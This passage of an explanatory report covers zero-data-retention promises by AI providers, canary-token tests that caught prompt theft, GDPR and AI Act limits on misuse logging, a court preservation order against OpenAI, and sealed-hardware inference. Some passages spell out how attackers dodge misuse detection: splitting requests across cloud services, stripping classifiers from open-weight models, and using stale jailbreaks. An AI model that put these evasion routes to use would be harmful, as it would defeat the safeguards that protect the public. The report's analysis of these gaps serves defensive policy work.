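The user's network address might help connect such accounts, but the provider often can't see it. Anthropic's API rejects requests sent directly from a web browser if the organisation has ZDR, so the customer has to send them from its own servers, as many companies would anyway to protect their API keys. All 40,000 users therefore reach Anthropic from the same few addresses.

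### Can a customer check the promise?

Customers can't observe a provider deleting their prompts from its servers. A stored prompt would show that the provider had broken its promise, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence that the prompts had been deleted.

Audits and certifications give customers some reassurance. In a SOC 2 Type II report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. An auditor can examine how the company has configured deletion and look for prompts in databases that shouldn't contain any. But auditors test samples of the systems the company has described, so they can miss a forgotten log, an undisclosed subcontractor or an intruder. Isolated hardware can offer stronger evidence by proving which software handled a request.

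Customers can also test a provider with a canary token, which is a secret they put in a prompt and use nowhere else, such as the password to an empty account. If someone later tries the password, that person must have read the prompt or a copy of it. The test can reveal a copy only if somebody uses the secret, so a provider that secretly stored every prompt would still pass if nobody tried the password.

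### Two million bait prompts

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test with about two million such prompts. Moore is the chief research officer of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. His team sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026, marking some as ZDR. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each prompt contained its own web links and login details, including working keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud.

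According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the design let Dragos trace each use of a secret to the exact prompt, model and privacy setting. The team also mapped the companies that handled a request on its way to the model. Each request included a link to an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address. Slightly faulty requests produced error messages that exposed each company in the chain. The team traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred that included a system it couldn't identify.

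Dragos discovered that attackers had broken into three companies that host AI models. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. The attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests along with the bait.

According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the attacker in the largest breach copied every request that Dragos sent to one host during a few short periods in late October. The host had rejected some of these requests before any model processed them, so Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived. If that is right, KBY Technologies points out, no retention setting could have protected those requests. In the other two breaches, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had marked as ZDR.

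Other people read the prompts without breaking into anything. Sellers on one marketplace for AI computing offered the lowest prices, turned on logging and collected the requests they received. One seller, working from a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in. The Hacker News reported that another company had been forwarding some of its customers' requests to this marketplace without telling them. The company has since told Dragos that it stopped.

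Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". The lab's systems also opened links in prompts that Dragos sent to American companies hosting the lab's models, so the text was apparently reaching the lab.

Opening a link doesn't prove that the lab stored the prompt, because software can open a link while the request is still being answered. Stronger evidence came twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, when someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and people opened it from six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had access to a stored copy.

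### Which companies had promised ZDR?

Dragos named neither the three hosts nor the Chinese lab, but some companies have since identified themselves. Most did so after action by OpenRouter, a gateway that passes its customers' requests to many other companies' models. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, published on 22 November 2026, announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's connection to one model. OpenRouter did not name the three providers, and neither it nor Dragos has said whether they are the three hosts that attackers broke into.

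OpenRouter linked to security notices from three hosts, Novita, Phala and Together AI. Together AI's *Security event* concerns prompts that customers sent in June and July 2026. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the company had saved samples for software testing and that one of its AI coding agents accidentally published a credential that gave access to them. An intruder downloaded the samples, which included five fake credentials that security researchers had planted. This overlaps with the Dragos study but does not establish that Together AI was one of the three breached hosts in that study.

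The Chinese AI company MiniMax published its own explanation on 24 November. According to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax's security monitoring system had extracted links from some requests, stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of the requests were marked ZDR. MiniMax said it had recorded only links and network addresses, and had since deleted the links and disabled the mechanism where it had found it. This closely resembles what Dragos saw at the unnamed lab.

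MiniMax's explanation matters for misuse detection because the system that broke the privacy setting was a security monitor. Checking links for malware is reasonable, but a link can contain a password or open a private document, so a log of links alone can expose a customer's secrets. A provider that promises ZDR has to apply it to its security tools as well as its main databases.

At least some of the companies that Dragos flagged had promised ZDR in some form. OpenRouter had listed their endpoints as eligible, and it described the findings as evidence that some providers were not upholding their data policies. However, OpenRouter removed some of the 125 endpoints only as a precaution, so not all of them are proven violations. The evidence is even weaker for the breached hosts, because a ZDR mark on a stolen request shows that the sender asked for ZDR but not that the host had agreed to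 it.

This kind of promise also differs from a contract with OpenAI or Anthropic. An OpenRouter customer asks for ZDR by adding a setting to each request, and OpenRouter then sends the request only to endpoints it considers eligible. The customer may never sign anything with the company that runs the model. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether OpenAI and Anthropic honour the contracts they negotiate. It also doesn't show how common breaches are, because the published figures give the number of prompts but not the number of companies tested.

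### What a thief can take

Deleting prompts can greatly reduce the damage from a breach, even if it can't prevent one. An intruder who spends three days inside a provider's systems might copy 33 days of traffic if the provider keeps prompts for 30 days, but only three days of traffic if it keeps nothing. The intruder at Together AI took samples that were available only because the company had saved them, whereas the attacker in Dragos's largest breach seems to have copied requests as they arrived.

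A copy that a provider keeps in breach of its promise to delete is also unlikely to help detect misuse. Prompts saved for software testing may never reach the people who investigate abuse. Even if they did, the provider could hardly ban a customer over them without admitting that it had kept them. Such a copy therefore exposes the customer to the privacy risk of storage with little safety benefit to the public.

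OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to test providers continuously, and they must pass validation before it restores their ZDR eligibility. Customers can run similar tests on a small scale. Dragos recommends that developers plant canary tokens in their own prompts, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*. Regular tests should catch careless providers and thieves who try every key they find, but a dishonest provider might learn to recognise the tokens and avoid using them.

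## What data-protection law allows providers to keep and infer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an AI provider to keep prompts to look for misuse if it can justify what it keeps, how long it keeps it and what it infers about people. Companies sometimes justify ZDR by saying that data-protection law forbids providers from storing their prompts, which is mostly wrong under the GDPR.

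Suppose a fraud analyst at a bank in Frankfurt uses an AI assistant that runs on a provider's API under ordinary terms. The bank sends the provider a scrambled identifier for each employee. Over 30 days the analyst sends 400 prompts. In several she asks how phishing kits collect passwords, and in one she asks for help with an email to her manager about a medical appointment. The provider stores the prompts, links them through her identifier and calculates how likely she is to be an attacker. All of this counts as processing personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person.

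### When a provider becomes a controller

Under the GDPR, the bank is the controller of the data from the analyst's ordinary work with the assistant, because it decides why and how to use that data. The provider is the bank's processor, and Article 28 requires it to follow the bank's documented instructions.

The abuse monitoring log fits this arrangement badly. The provider keeps it to enforce its own rules and to protect people outside the bank, and the bank may not want it at all. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the regulation by deciding the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. It then needs its own legal basis, has to answer requests from the people whose data it processes, and can face a controller's fines. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the EU's national regulators, treats the storage period as an "essential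 means" that only a controller may decide, in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor* (2021). A provider that decides alone to keep prompts for 30 days is therefore probably acting as a controller, even if the contract calls it a processor.

The bank could solve this by instructing the provider to monitor for misuse on the bank's behalf. That works well for monitoring that serves the bank, such as spotting a stolen API key. It works less well when the provider compares the analyst's prompts with other customers' prompts to find a weapons project, because no single customer decides on that comparison or benefits much from it.

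Alternatively, the bank and the provider can accept that the provider is a separate controller for safety monitoring. The bank then needs a legal basis for passing on its employees' and customers' data for that purpose, and must tell them about it. This is lawful if done properly, but it creates more work for the bank's lawyers. ZDR avoids most of that work, which may be why a cautious legal department asks for it even where the law would allow the provider to keep a log.

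### Justifying 30 days of storage

A controller needs one of the legal bases in Article 6. Consent would rarely work for the analyst, because an employee can't easily refuse her employer. The most likely basis is legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f). The provider has to identify a legitimate interest and show that the processing is necessary for it and that the analyst's rights do not outweigh it.

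Two of the GDPR's recitals (explanatory passages that guide how courts read the articles) help the provider. Recital 47 recognises preventing fraud as a legitimate interest, and Recital 49 recognises network and information security, including stopping unauthorised access and the spread of malicious code. Both cover only what is strictly necessary. Recital 49 closely fits detecting a stolen key, but it fits less well when a customer writes malware to use on somebody else, because the network at risk isn't the provider's. Neither recital mentions biological weapons, but the interests they list are only examples, and Article 6 also covers the interests of third parties.

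The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* on AI models, from December 2024, includes two similar interests, detecting fraudulent behaviour and improving threat detection, among its examples of interests that may be legitimate. The EDPB's 2025 draft guidelines on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also treat legitimate interests as a possible legal basis for processing personal data when platforms look for illegal content on their own initiative.

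A provider must still describe its purpose carefully. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a commercial company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in collecting data to share with police, because fighting crime is unrelated to its business. Keeping attackers off its own service is therefore a much safer purpose, legally, for an AI company than gathering evidence for prosecutors.

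Necessity is harder to prove than a legitimate interest. The provider has to show that it couldn't protect its service about as well with less data. For example, it could store only suspicious prompts, as Google Cloud does for most of Google's own models, or keep a short inventory of what each user has obtained, as the Magnet monitor does. The provider would have to explain why these alternatives miss too much misuse.

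Article 5 of the GDPR adds two limits. Under purpose limitation, a provider that collects prompts to detect misuse can't later use them for an incompatible purpose, such as advertising. Under storage limitation, it can keep identifiable data only as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't specify a number of days, so neither 30 days nor Google's 55 is automatically lawful or unlawful. A provider could justify 30 days much better if it could show how many of its confirmed cases a seven-day log would have missed.

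The analyst can also object to the monitoring under Article 21, and the provider must then show compelling grounds to continue. An attacker has the same right, but a provider with good evidence against him should be able to show them easily.

### Prompts about illness and crime

The analyst's email about her medical appointment creates a more serious problem. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveals a person's health, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation or certain other sensitive matters, unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests are not one of the exceptions. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the ban also covers data from which someone could infer such facts. In the *Meta* case it added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole collection under the ban.

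Nearly any large log of prompts will contain sensitive data, and none of the exceptions in Article 9 fits misuse monitoring well. Explicit consent is unreliable in the workplace. The exception for legal claims could cover evidence of a particular attack, but is unlikely to cover millions of harmless prompts. The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law. Article 9 is therefore the best legal argument against keeping everything, and it is probably strongest against a provider that acts as a controller, since that provider can't rely on the bank's own exception.

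Article 10 allows a company to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or if EU or national law authorises it. It is unclear whether an estimated 70% chance of phishing counts as data about an offence. Recording that the analyst may have broken the provider's usage rules is safer than labelling her a suspected criminal, although a regulator would consider how the company uses the record as well as its label.

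British law is more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made preventing and detecting crime a recognised legitimate interest, so a company no longer has to weigh it against the user's rights, though the processing must still be necessary. An older statute also allows some processing of sensitive data to detect unlawful acts, if there is a substantial public interest.

### From prompts to a risk score

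Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability or behaviour. A classifier that scores one prompt for malware evaluates only the text, but a provider that combines 400 such scores into a judgment about the user who wrote the prompts is almost certainly profiling that user.

Profiling is legal if it meets the conditions above. Article 22 restricts only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the provider's software merely blocks the analyst from the assistant, the effect is probably not significant enough, because she loses only one tool at work, but a suspension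 by the bank clearly would be.

If the bank suspended her because of the provider's score, the provider may itself have made an automated decision. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar situation in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have fallen outside Article 22, and the bank could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

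By the same reasoning, an AI provider that sends the bank a high risk score might be making an automated decision about the analyst, if the bank usually suspends whoever gets one. To avoid this, someone at the bank has to review the case with the authority and the information to disagree with the score. Deleting the analyst's prompts protects her privacy, but it can also make it harder for her to clear her name. A reviewer who saw only "87% likely to be phishing" would not know that the prompts match her job, and could do little but accept the score.

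People subject to such decisions can also demand an explanation. In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice held that an Austrian woman denied a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles behind the result. A company that considers this information a trade secret has to submit it to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. An AI provider would worry that a full explanation could teach attackers how to lower their scores.

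A provider could reduce its obligations by deleting the text and keeping only scores under the scrambled identifiers. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way of identifying the people it concerns. That might apply to a provider that can't link the analyst's identifier to her name, but the text of her prompts would still be personal data if it included emails she had signed. European law thus gives providers a reason to keep only the scores, which are the least useful evidence for telling an attacker from a fraud analyst.

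### Does the law forbid retention?

| What the provider does | Position under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Keeps all prompts indefinitely in case they prove useful | Prohibited |
| Keeps prompts for 30 days to detect misuse | Permitted if the provider can justify the purpose, the period and the safeguards |
| Keeps health data on the basis of legitimate interests alone | Prohibited |
| Scores a user from 30 days of prompts | Permitted with a similar justification |
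| Lets the score alone decide something serious | Prohibited, apart from the exceptions in Article 22 |
| Deletes prompts immediately after answering | Permitted, but not generally required |

Other laws can be stricter for particular customers. Lawyers and doctors have duties of professional secrecy, and in Germany an elected works council has a say over technology that can monitor employees. But much of the demand for ZDR comes from contracts, such as a bank's promise to its own clients that no outside company will store their data. That is a good reason for wanting deletion, but the bank can renegotiate a contract, whereas it can't renegotiate a legal requirement such as Article 9.

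The main American health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), does not require technology companies to delete each prompt immediately, though customers often claim it does. It lets a hospital share patient data with a company that signs a business associate agreement, which limits how the company may use the data. In November 2026, OpenAI let customers with such an agreement process patient data even under two newer arrangements in which it may retain text for safety purposes, once it had set up their accounts for this. OpenAI itself chose to require ZDR for one health-related use, searching stored web pages.

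### Local storage can reduce monitoring

The GDPR lets companies send data outside Europe under certain safeguards. In September 2025, the EU's General Court upheld the main arrangement for sending it to certified companies in the United States. Many customers still want their data stored locally, because their own rules require it or because they distrust foreign governments.

OpenAI stores data in Japan only for customers who keep their text out of the abuse monitoring log. In November 2026 OpenAI set the same condition in seven other regions, including Britain, Australia and South Korea, and a looser one in Europe. Customers in all nine regions also had to sign a contract amendment on retention. An American company could store its data in the United States and leave the ordinary abuse monitoring log on.

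OpenAI may have little to store locally for a ZDR customer apart from uploaded files and batch jobs. In seven of the nine regions, OpenAI did not promise to run the model locally, so an Australian customer's prompts might still be processed abroad. Account and usage data could be stored anywhere. OpenAI doesn't explain the condition, but it may be simpler to stop logging text than to build a separate monitoring system for each region. A government that encouraged local storage to gain more control over its citizens' data could therefore leave OpenAI less able to detect misuse in that country.

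### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, so that people can trace what went wrong. Articles 19 and 26 require both the company that supplies such a system and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise.

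These duties do not yet apply. The law firm Cooley explains that they were due to start in August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the delay covers AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and other fields. For AI in products that already need safety approval, the date is now 2 August 2028.

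Even then, the Act will not necessarily conflict with ZDR. Suppose the Frankfurt bank builds a tool for assessing loans on a provider's model. The bank would have to keep logs of the tool's operation, but it could keep them on its own servers while the model provider deleted every prompt. The logs would have to record relevant events, but not necessarily the full text of every exchange. They could help an investigator if the bank shared them, but they would not let the provider compare the bank with its other customers.

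The Act could also affect the analyst's risk score. Annex III covers AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A provider that marketed its scores to employers to find untrustworthy staff might be supplying a high-risk system, which would carry its own logging duties. The provider would have a stronger case against that classification if it used the scores only to protect its service.

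### The New York Times preservation order

Courts can also require a provider to keep data it promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. Eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting brought similar cases. The news organisations also alleged that people used ChatGPT to read articles without paying, and wanted its conversation records as evidence.

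OpenAI kept most conversations but deleted some, mainly those that users had chosen to delete. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. The plaintiffs raised the issue again on 12 May in a letter suggesting that the number of deleted chats was significant. The next day, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

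Wang was concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely to delete their chats. OpenAI (2025) objected that the plaintiffs had no evidence of this, and that it already had tens of billions of conversations they could sample. It said the plaintiffs had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted preserved was irrelevant to their claims. OpenAI also pointed out that API customers couldn't delete individual requests from its 30-day log, and so couldn't remove evidence of what they had done, but Wang kept API data under the order.

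At a hearing on 27 May, Wang told OpenAI that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order a month later. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

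The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and the ordinary API, according to Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers using ZDR. Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, explained that the order did not affect ZDR prompts because OpenAI never stored them. Enterprise customers were less protected because OpenAI did store their conversations, so they relied on the judge to exclude them from the order. For a law firm choosing between ordinary API terms and ZDR, this is strong evidence that a court can override a promise to delete data after 30 days.

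The order also put OpenAI in a difficult position in Europe. Under the GDPR, a legal obligation can justify processing only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so an American court order doesn't qualify. Article 17 allows a company to refuse a deletion request if it needs the data for legal claims, which might have helped OpenAI. When asked whether the order violated the GDPR, the company said only that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards.

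OpenAI and the plaintiffs agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve data as of 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. OpenAI also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to dozens of listed websites, regardless of where the users were.

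The order made OpenAI keep an enormous amount of text but did not help it detect misuse, because the data sat in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. If a hacker had deleted his chats in June 2025, OpenAI might still have had them but been unable to use them to find him.

### Twenty million chats

The plaintiffs also wanted to read conversations, and this dispute was mainly about chats that users had never deleted. In July 2025 they asked for a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, and the plaintiffs accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026, according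 to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He found that she had adequately weighed users' privacy, given the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing order restricting use of the material.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the chats were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. They therefore predate the preservation order, and they did not include the API or ChatGPT's business and education plans. If the 99.994% figure also held for this sample, at most about 1,200 of the 20 million chats would have been relevant to the copyright case, and the other users had done nothing to involve themselves in it.

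OpenAI complied, but the parties then disputed how much it had redacted. On 15 January Wang called the redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them quickly and remove less, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). Removing names also protects people imperfectly, since someone who describes an illness, a town and an employer may still be recognisable.

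Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, dating from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. Anthropic agreed to produce five million of its users' conversations in another case, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

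The plaintiffs still believe that OpenAI kept or produced too little. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish the company for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI had earlier denied deleting any data in response to the litigation. As of 2 November 2026, the court had not decided whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

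## Models run in partner clouds, on customers' machines or in sealed hardware

The court in New York could make OpenAI preserve its users' chats because OpenAI had them. But many prompts never reach the model's developer. A developer may supply its model to a cloud company, install it in a customer's building, or publish it for anyone to download. It can also run the model itself in sealed hardware that its own staff can't see inside.

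| Where the model runs | Example | Who could monitor | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API | OpenAI's API | The developer and the customer | The text, which the developer does not store after answering if the customer has ZDR; account data |
| A partner's cloud | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | The partner and the customer | Whatever the partner agrees to share |
| The customer's premises | Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | The customer | Whatever the customer agrees to send |
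| A disconnected network | The same product without an internet connection | The customer | Nothing |
| Anywhere, with open weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Whoever runs the model | Nothing |

Few laws require these companies to look for misuse. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to read prompts. Most of the companies' duties come from contracts, which usually make the customer responsible for its own users.

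### Partner clouds

Amazon runs Bedrock's models in its own accounts. Its documentation said in 2025 that the models' developers had no access to those accounts and so could not see prompts, responses or logs. Amazon and OpenAI launched a service called Bedrock Managed Agents in September 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026).

A partner can monitor as thoroughly as a developer. Google Cloud, for example, logs every prompt sent to Claude Fable. A cloud company may also know things the developer doesn't, such as whether the same customer has rented servers that are scanning other people's networks. But it probably knows less about how people misuse a particular model, and it sees only the requests that come through its own service.

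That last limit helps an attacker who splits requests across services. The attacker in the earlier calculation sends 20 requests, and each one doubles the odds of misuse, which start at 1 to 1,000,000. If the attacker sends five requests to each of four cloud services, the odds at each service reach only 32 to 1,000,000, even if it keeps every score. To reach even odds, the four services would have to pool their scores and have some way to tell that four accounts with different names and payment cards belong to the same person.

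Rival companies exchange tips. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the fake political posts in Kenya, but OpenAI had presumably already found something worth reporting. To pool weak evidence, companies would have to exchange scores on huge numbers of people, nearly all of them innocent, which would be hard to justify under data-protection law.

### Proprietary models on the customer's premises

Since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, which puts Google's software on servers in the customer's building. Banks and governments can buy a version with no connection to the internet. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos National Laboratory planned to move to a classified network.

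On a disconnected network, only the customer can monitor how the model is used. A nuclear weapons laboratory can do this well, since it has vetted its users, knows each of them by name and keeps audit records. The arrangement works much worse if the customer itself misuses the model. A security ministry that used a model to track its critics would hold all the evidence and have no reason to report itself, so the developer's main safeguard is its choice of customers.

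Classifiers installed with the model can block requests without a network connection, but the developer can't see what they blocked. The software could save its alerts for a visiting engineer to collect, but the customer would have to allow this, and a classified site probably wouldn't. The classifiers also get out of date. If attackers discover a new jailbreak in January and the next update arrives in June, the jailbreak works for five months. Even if the developer learns of misuse and ends the contract, it can't switch the model off remotely and can only wait for the built-in licence to expire, if there is one.

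A developer that installs its model on someone else's machines also worries that the model will be stolen, and sealed hardware can help prevent this. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sketches a design that protects both the customer's data and the developer's model.

### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The Chinese lab Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and it cannot know what people do with their copies.

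Someone who runs such a model can leave out any separate classifiers and retrain the model to refuse less. No abuse monitoring log exists unless that person creates one. A large model needs expensive servers, which most people rent, so a hosting company may still have a name, a payment record and a pattern of heavy use. A victim of a break-in may have logs too, but none of these records contains the prompts.

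Many people who use open-weight models pay a host to run them, and the host could screen and log requests much as OpenAI does. It may have little reason to, since it didn't develop the model and privacy is part of what it sells. Phala's *Private Inference* offers open-weight models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, in sealed hardware with no logs, so neither the developer nor the host can read the conversation.

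### How sealed processing works

A trusted execution environment is isolated hardware that processes data its operator cannot read. It can protect a customer against thefts that deletion can't prevent. In the largest breach that Dragos found, for example, the attacker copied incoming requests, which would have been encrypted if the customer had used this hardware.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise a patient's notes. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open design for this, built on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips (GPUs). The design works roughly as follows.

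1. When the server starts, its processor creates an isolated virtual machine and encrypts the machine's memory. Software inside generates a private key, which never leaves, and a matching public key.
2. The processor and the GPU produce a report that includes a fingerprint of the software they have loaded. A verifier independent of the service's operator checks the report and signs a statement that contains the fingerprint and the public key. This is remote attestation.
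3. The hospital's software checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with one it trusts, and confirms that the public key is the right one. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
4. It encrypts the notes so that only the sealed machine can read them. A relay run by another company hides the hospital's network address, and the provider's gateway passes the notes on without being able to open them.
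5. The sealed machine decrypts the notes and runs the model. Data stay encrypted on the way between the processor and the GPU.
6. The machine encrypts the summary for the hospital. Before sending it, the machine wipes the notes and the model's intermediate calculations, because researchers have managed to reconstruct prompts from such calculations.

The hardware does not enforce the last step. The hospital can use attestation to check which program is running, but it also has to know that the program wipes its memory and doesn't send a copy somewhere first.

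### What the customer still has to trust

A fingerprint is useful only if someone can match it to source code that people have read. That requires a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the published code gets exactly the same program and so the same fingerprint. *OpenPcc* reviewed six earlier designs, including Apple's, Google's and Anthropic's, and found none that let an outsider rebuild and check a complete working service in this way. The security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's system and rated its lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem, because a tiny change to one program could open a back door.

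The customer also has to trust the chip makers. Apple runs its service on its own chips, so the company that promises not to look at users' data also makes the hardware that is supposed to stop it. Using Intel or NVIDIA chips separates the two roles, but those chips have weaknesses too. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to defeat protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. They could extract the secret keys that attestation depends on, and an attacker with such a key could make an unsealed machine pass the hospital's checks.

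The attack requires physical access to a server, which rules out most hackers but not the provider. Apple takes X-ray and optical scans of its circuit boards during manufacture and later checks a sample of machines for tampering. It also routes requests so that someone who has compromised one machine can't direct a chosen person's requests to that machine.

Customers tend to overlook the program that performs the checks in step 3. If the provider wrote it and can update it at will, the customer still has to trust the provider. Encryption also leaves the size and timing of messages visible. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that an eavesdropper could often identify an encrypted chat's topic from these alone.

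| System | Hardware | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute (2024) | Apple's own chips | The programs Apple runs and part of their source code |
| Meta Private Processing for WhatsApp (2025) | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs | Outside audits; builds only partly reproducible |
| Google Private AI Compute (2025) | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | A summary of an outside audit; no code or programs |
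| OpenAI Private Inference (pilot, November 2026) | Not disclosed | Technical design not disclosed |

A customer's prompts are harder to read in all of these systems than under an ordinary promise to delete them. An employee would have to alter attested software or tamper with a machine to read them, whereas under an ordinary contract changing a logging setting might be enough.

### Why not compute on encrypted data?

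Sealed hardware slows language models only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024), a study from Phala's network, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests, and almost none for large models with long texts. Most of the slowdown came from moving encrypted data between the processor and the GPU. *OpenPcc*'s layer of checks and encryption added a further single-digit percentage to the GPU's computing time on a small model, Llama-3 8B. If both slowdowns were at the top of their ranges, a request would take about a sixth longer.

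In principle, a provider could avoid trusting hardware by using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply numbers while they remain encrypted. The provider would never have the key, so breaking into its machines would not reveal the data.

Running a model on encrypted data takes much more arithmetic than running it on unencrypted data. Encryption packs numbers into much larger objects, so every addition and multiplication takes far more work. Each operation also adds a little random noise, and the computer has to run a slow procedure to reduce the noise before it corrupts the answer. Language models also use some functions that aren't made of additions and multiplications, which the system has to approximate with long chains of both.

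*OpenPcc* puts the speed of THOR, a recent system of this kind, at about 0.2 tokens a second. At that rate a 400-token answer, or about 300 words, would take more than half an hour. OpenAI's fastest tier for GPT-6 Astra produces up to 300 tokens a second, according to 凤凰网, and at that speed would finish the same answer in under two seconds. The gap would be wider if both ran models of the same size, because THOR's tests used BERT, a small model from 2018.

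### A classifier inside sealed hardware

Sealed hardware keeps people from reading a prompt, but software inside it must still read the prompt for the model to answer. A classifier can run in sealed hardware too. On WhatsApp, Meta uses a separate sealed machine to check whether AI-written summaries of messages comply with its standards.

A sealed classifier can block a request without any data leaving the hardware. But for the provider to suspend a persistent attacker, the classifier has to release a safety signal, such as "malware, severity 3", with some way of identifying the account.

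A dishonest provider could write a classifier that leaks text by encoding it in such signals. If the classifier has eight categories and four levels of severity, each request has 33 possible outcomes, including no alert, so it can leak at most about five bits of information. Over a million requests, that comes to about 630 kilobytes, roughly the length of a novel. If the hardware releases at most one signal per customer at a fixed time each day, the limit falls to about 230 bytes a year, or a couple of sentences.

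Limiting the classifier's output in this way protects the text, but a single bit can still reveal that somebody has asked about an abortion or is organising a strike. The customer therefore needs to know what the classifier is designed to detect as well as how much it can output.

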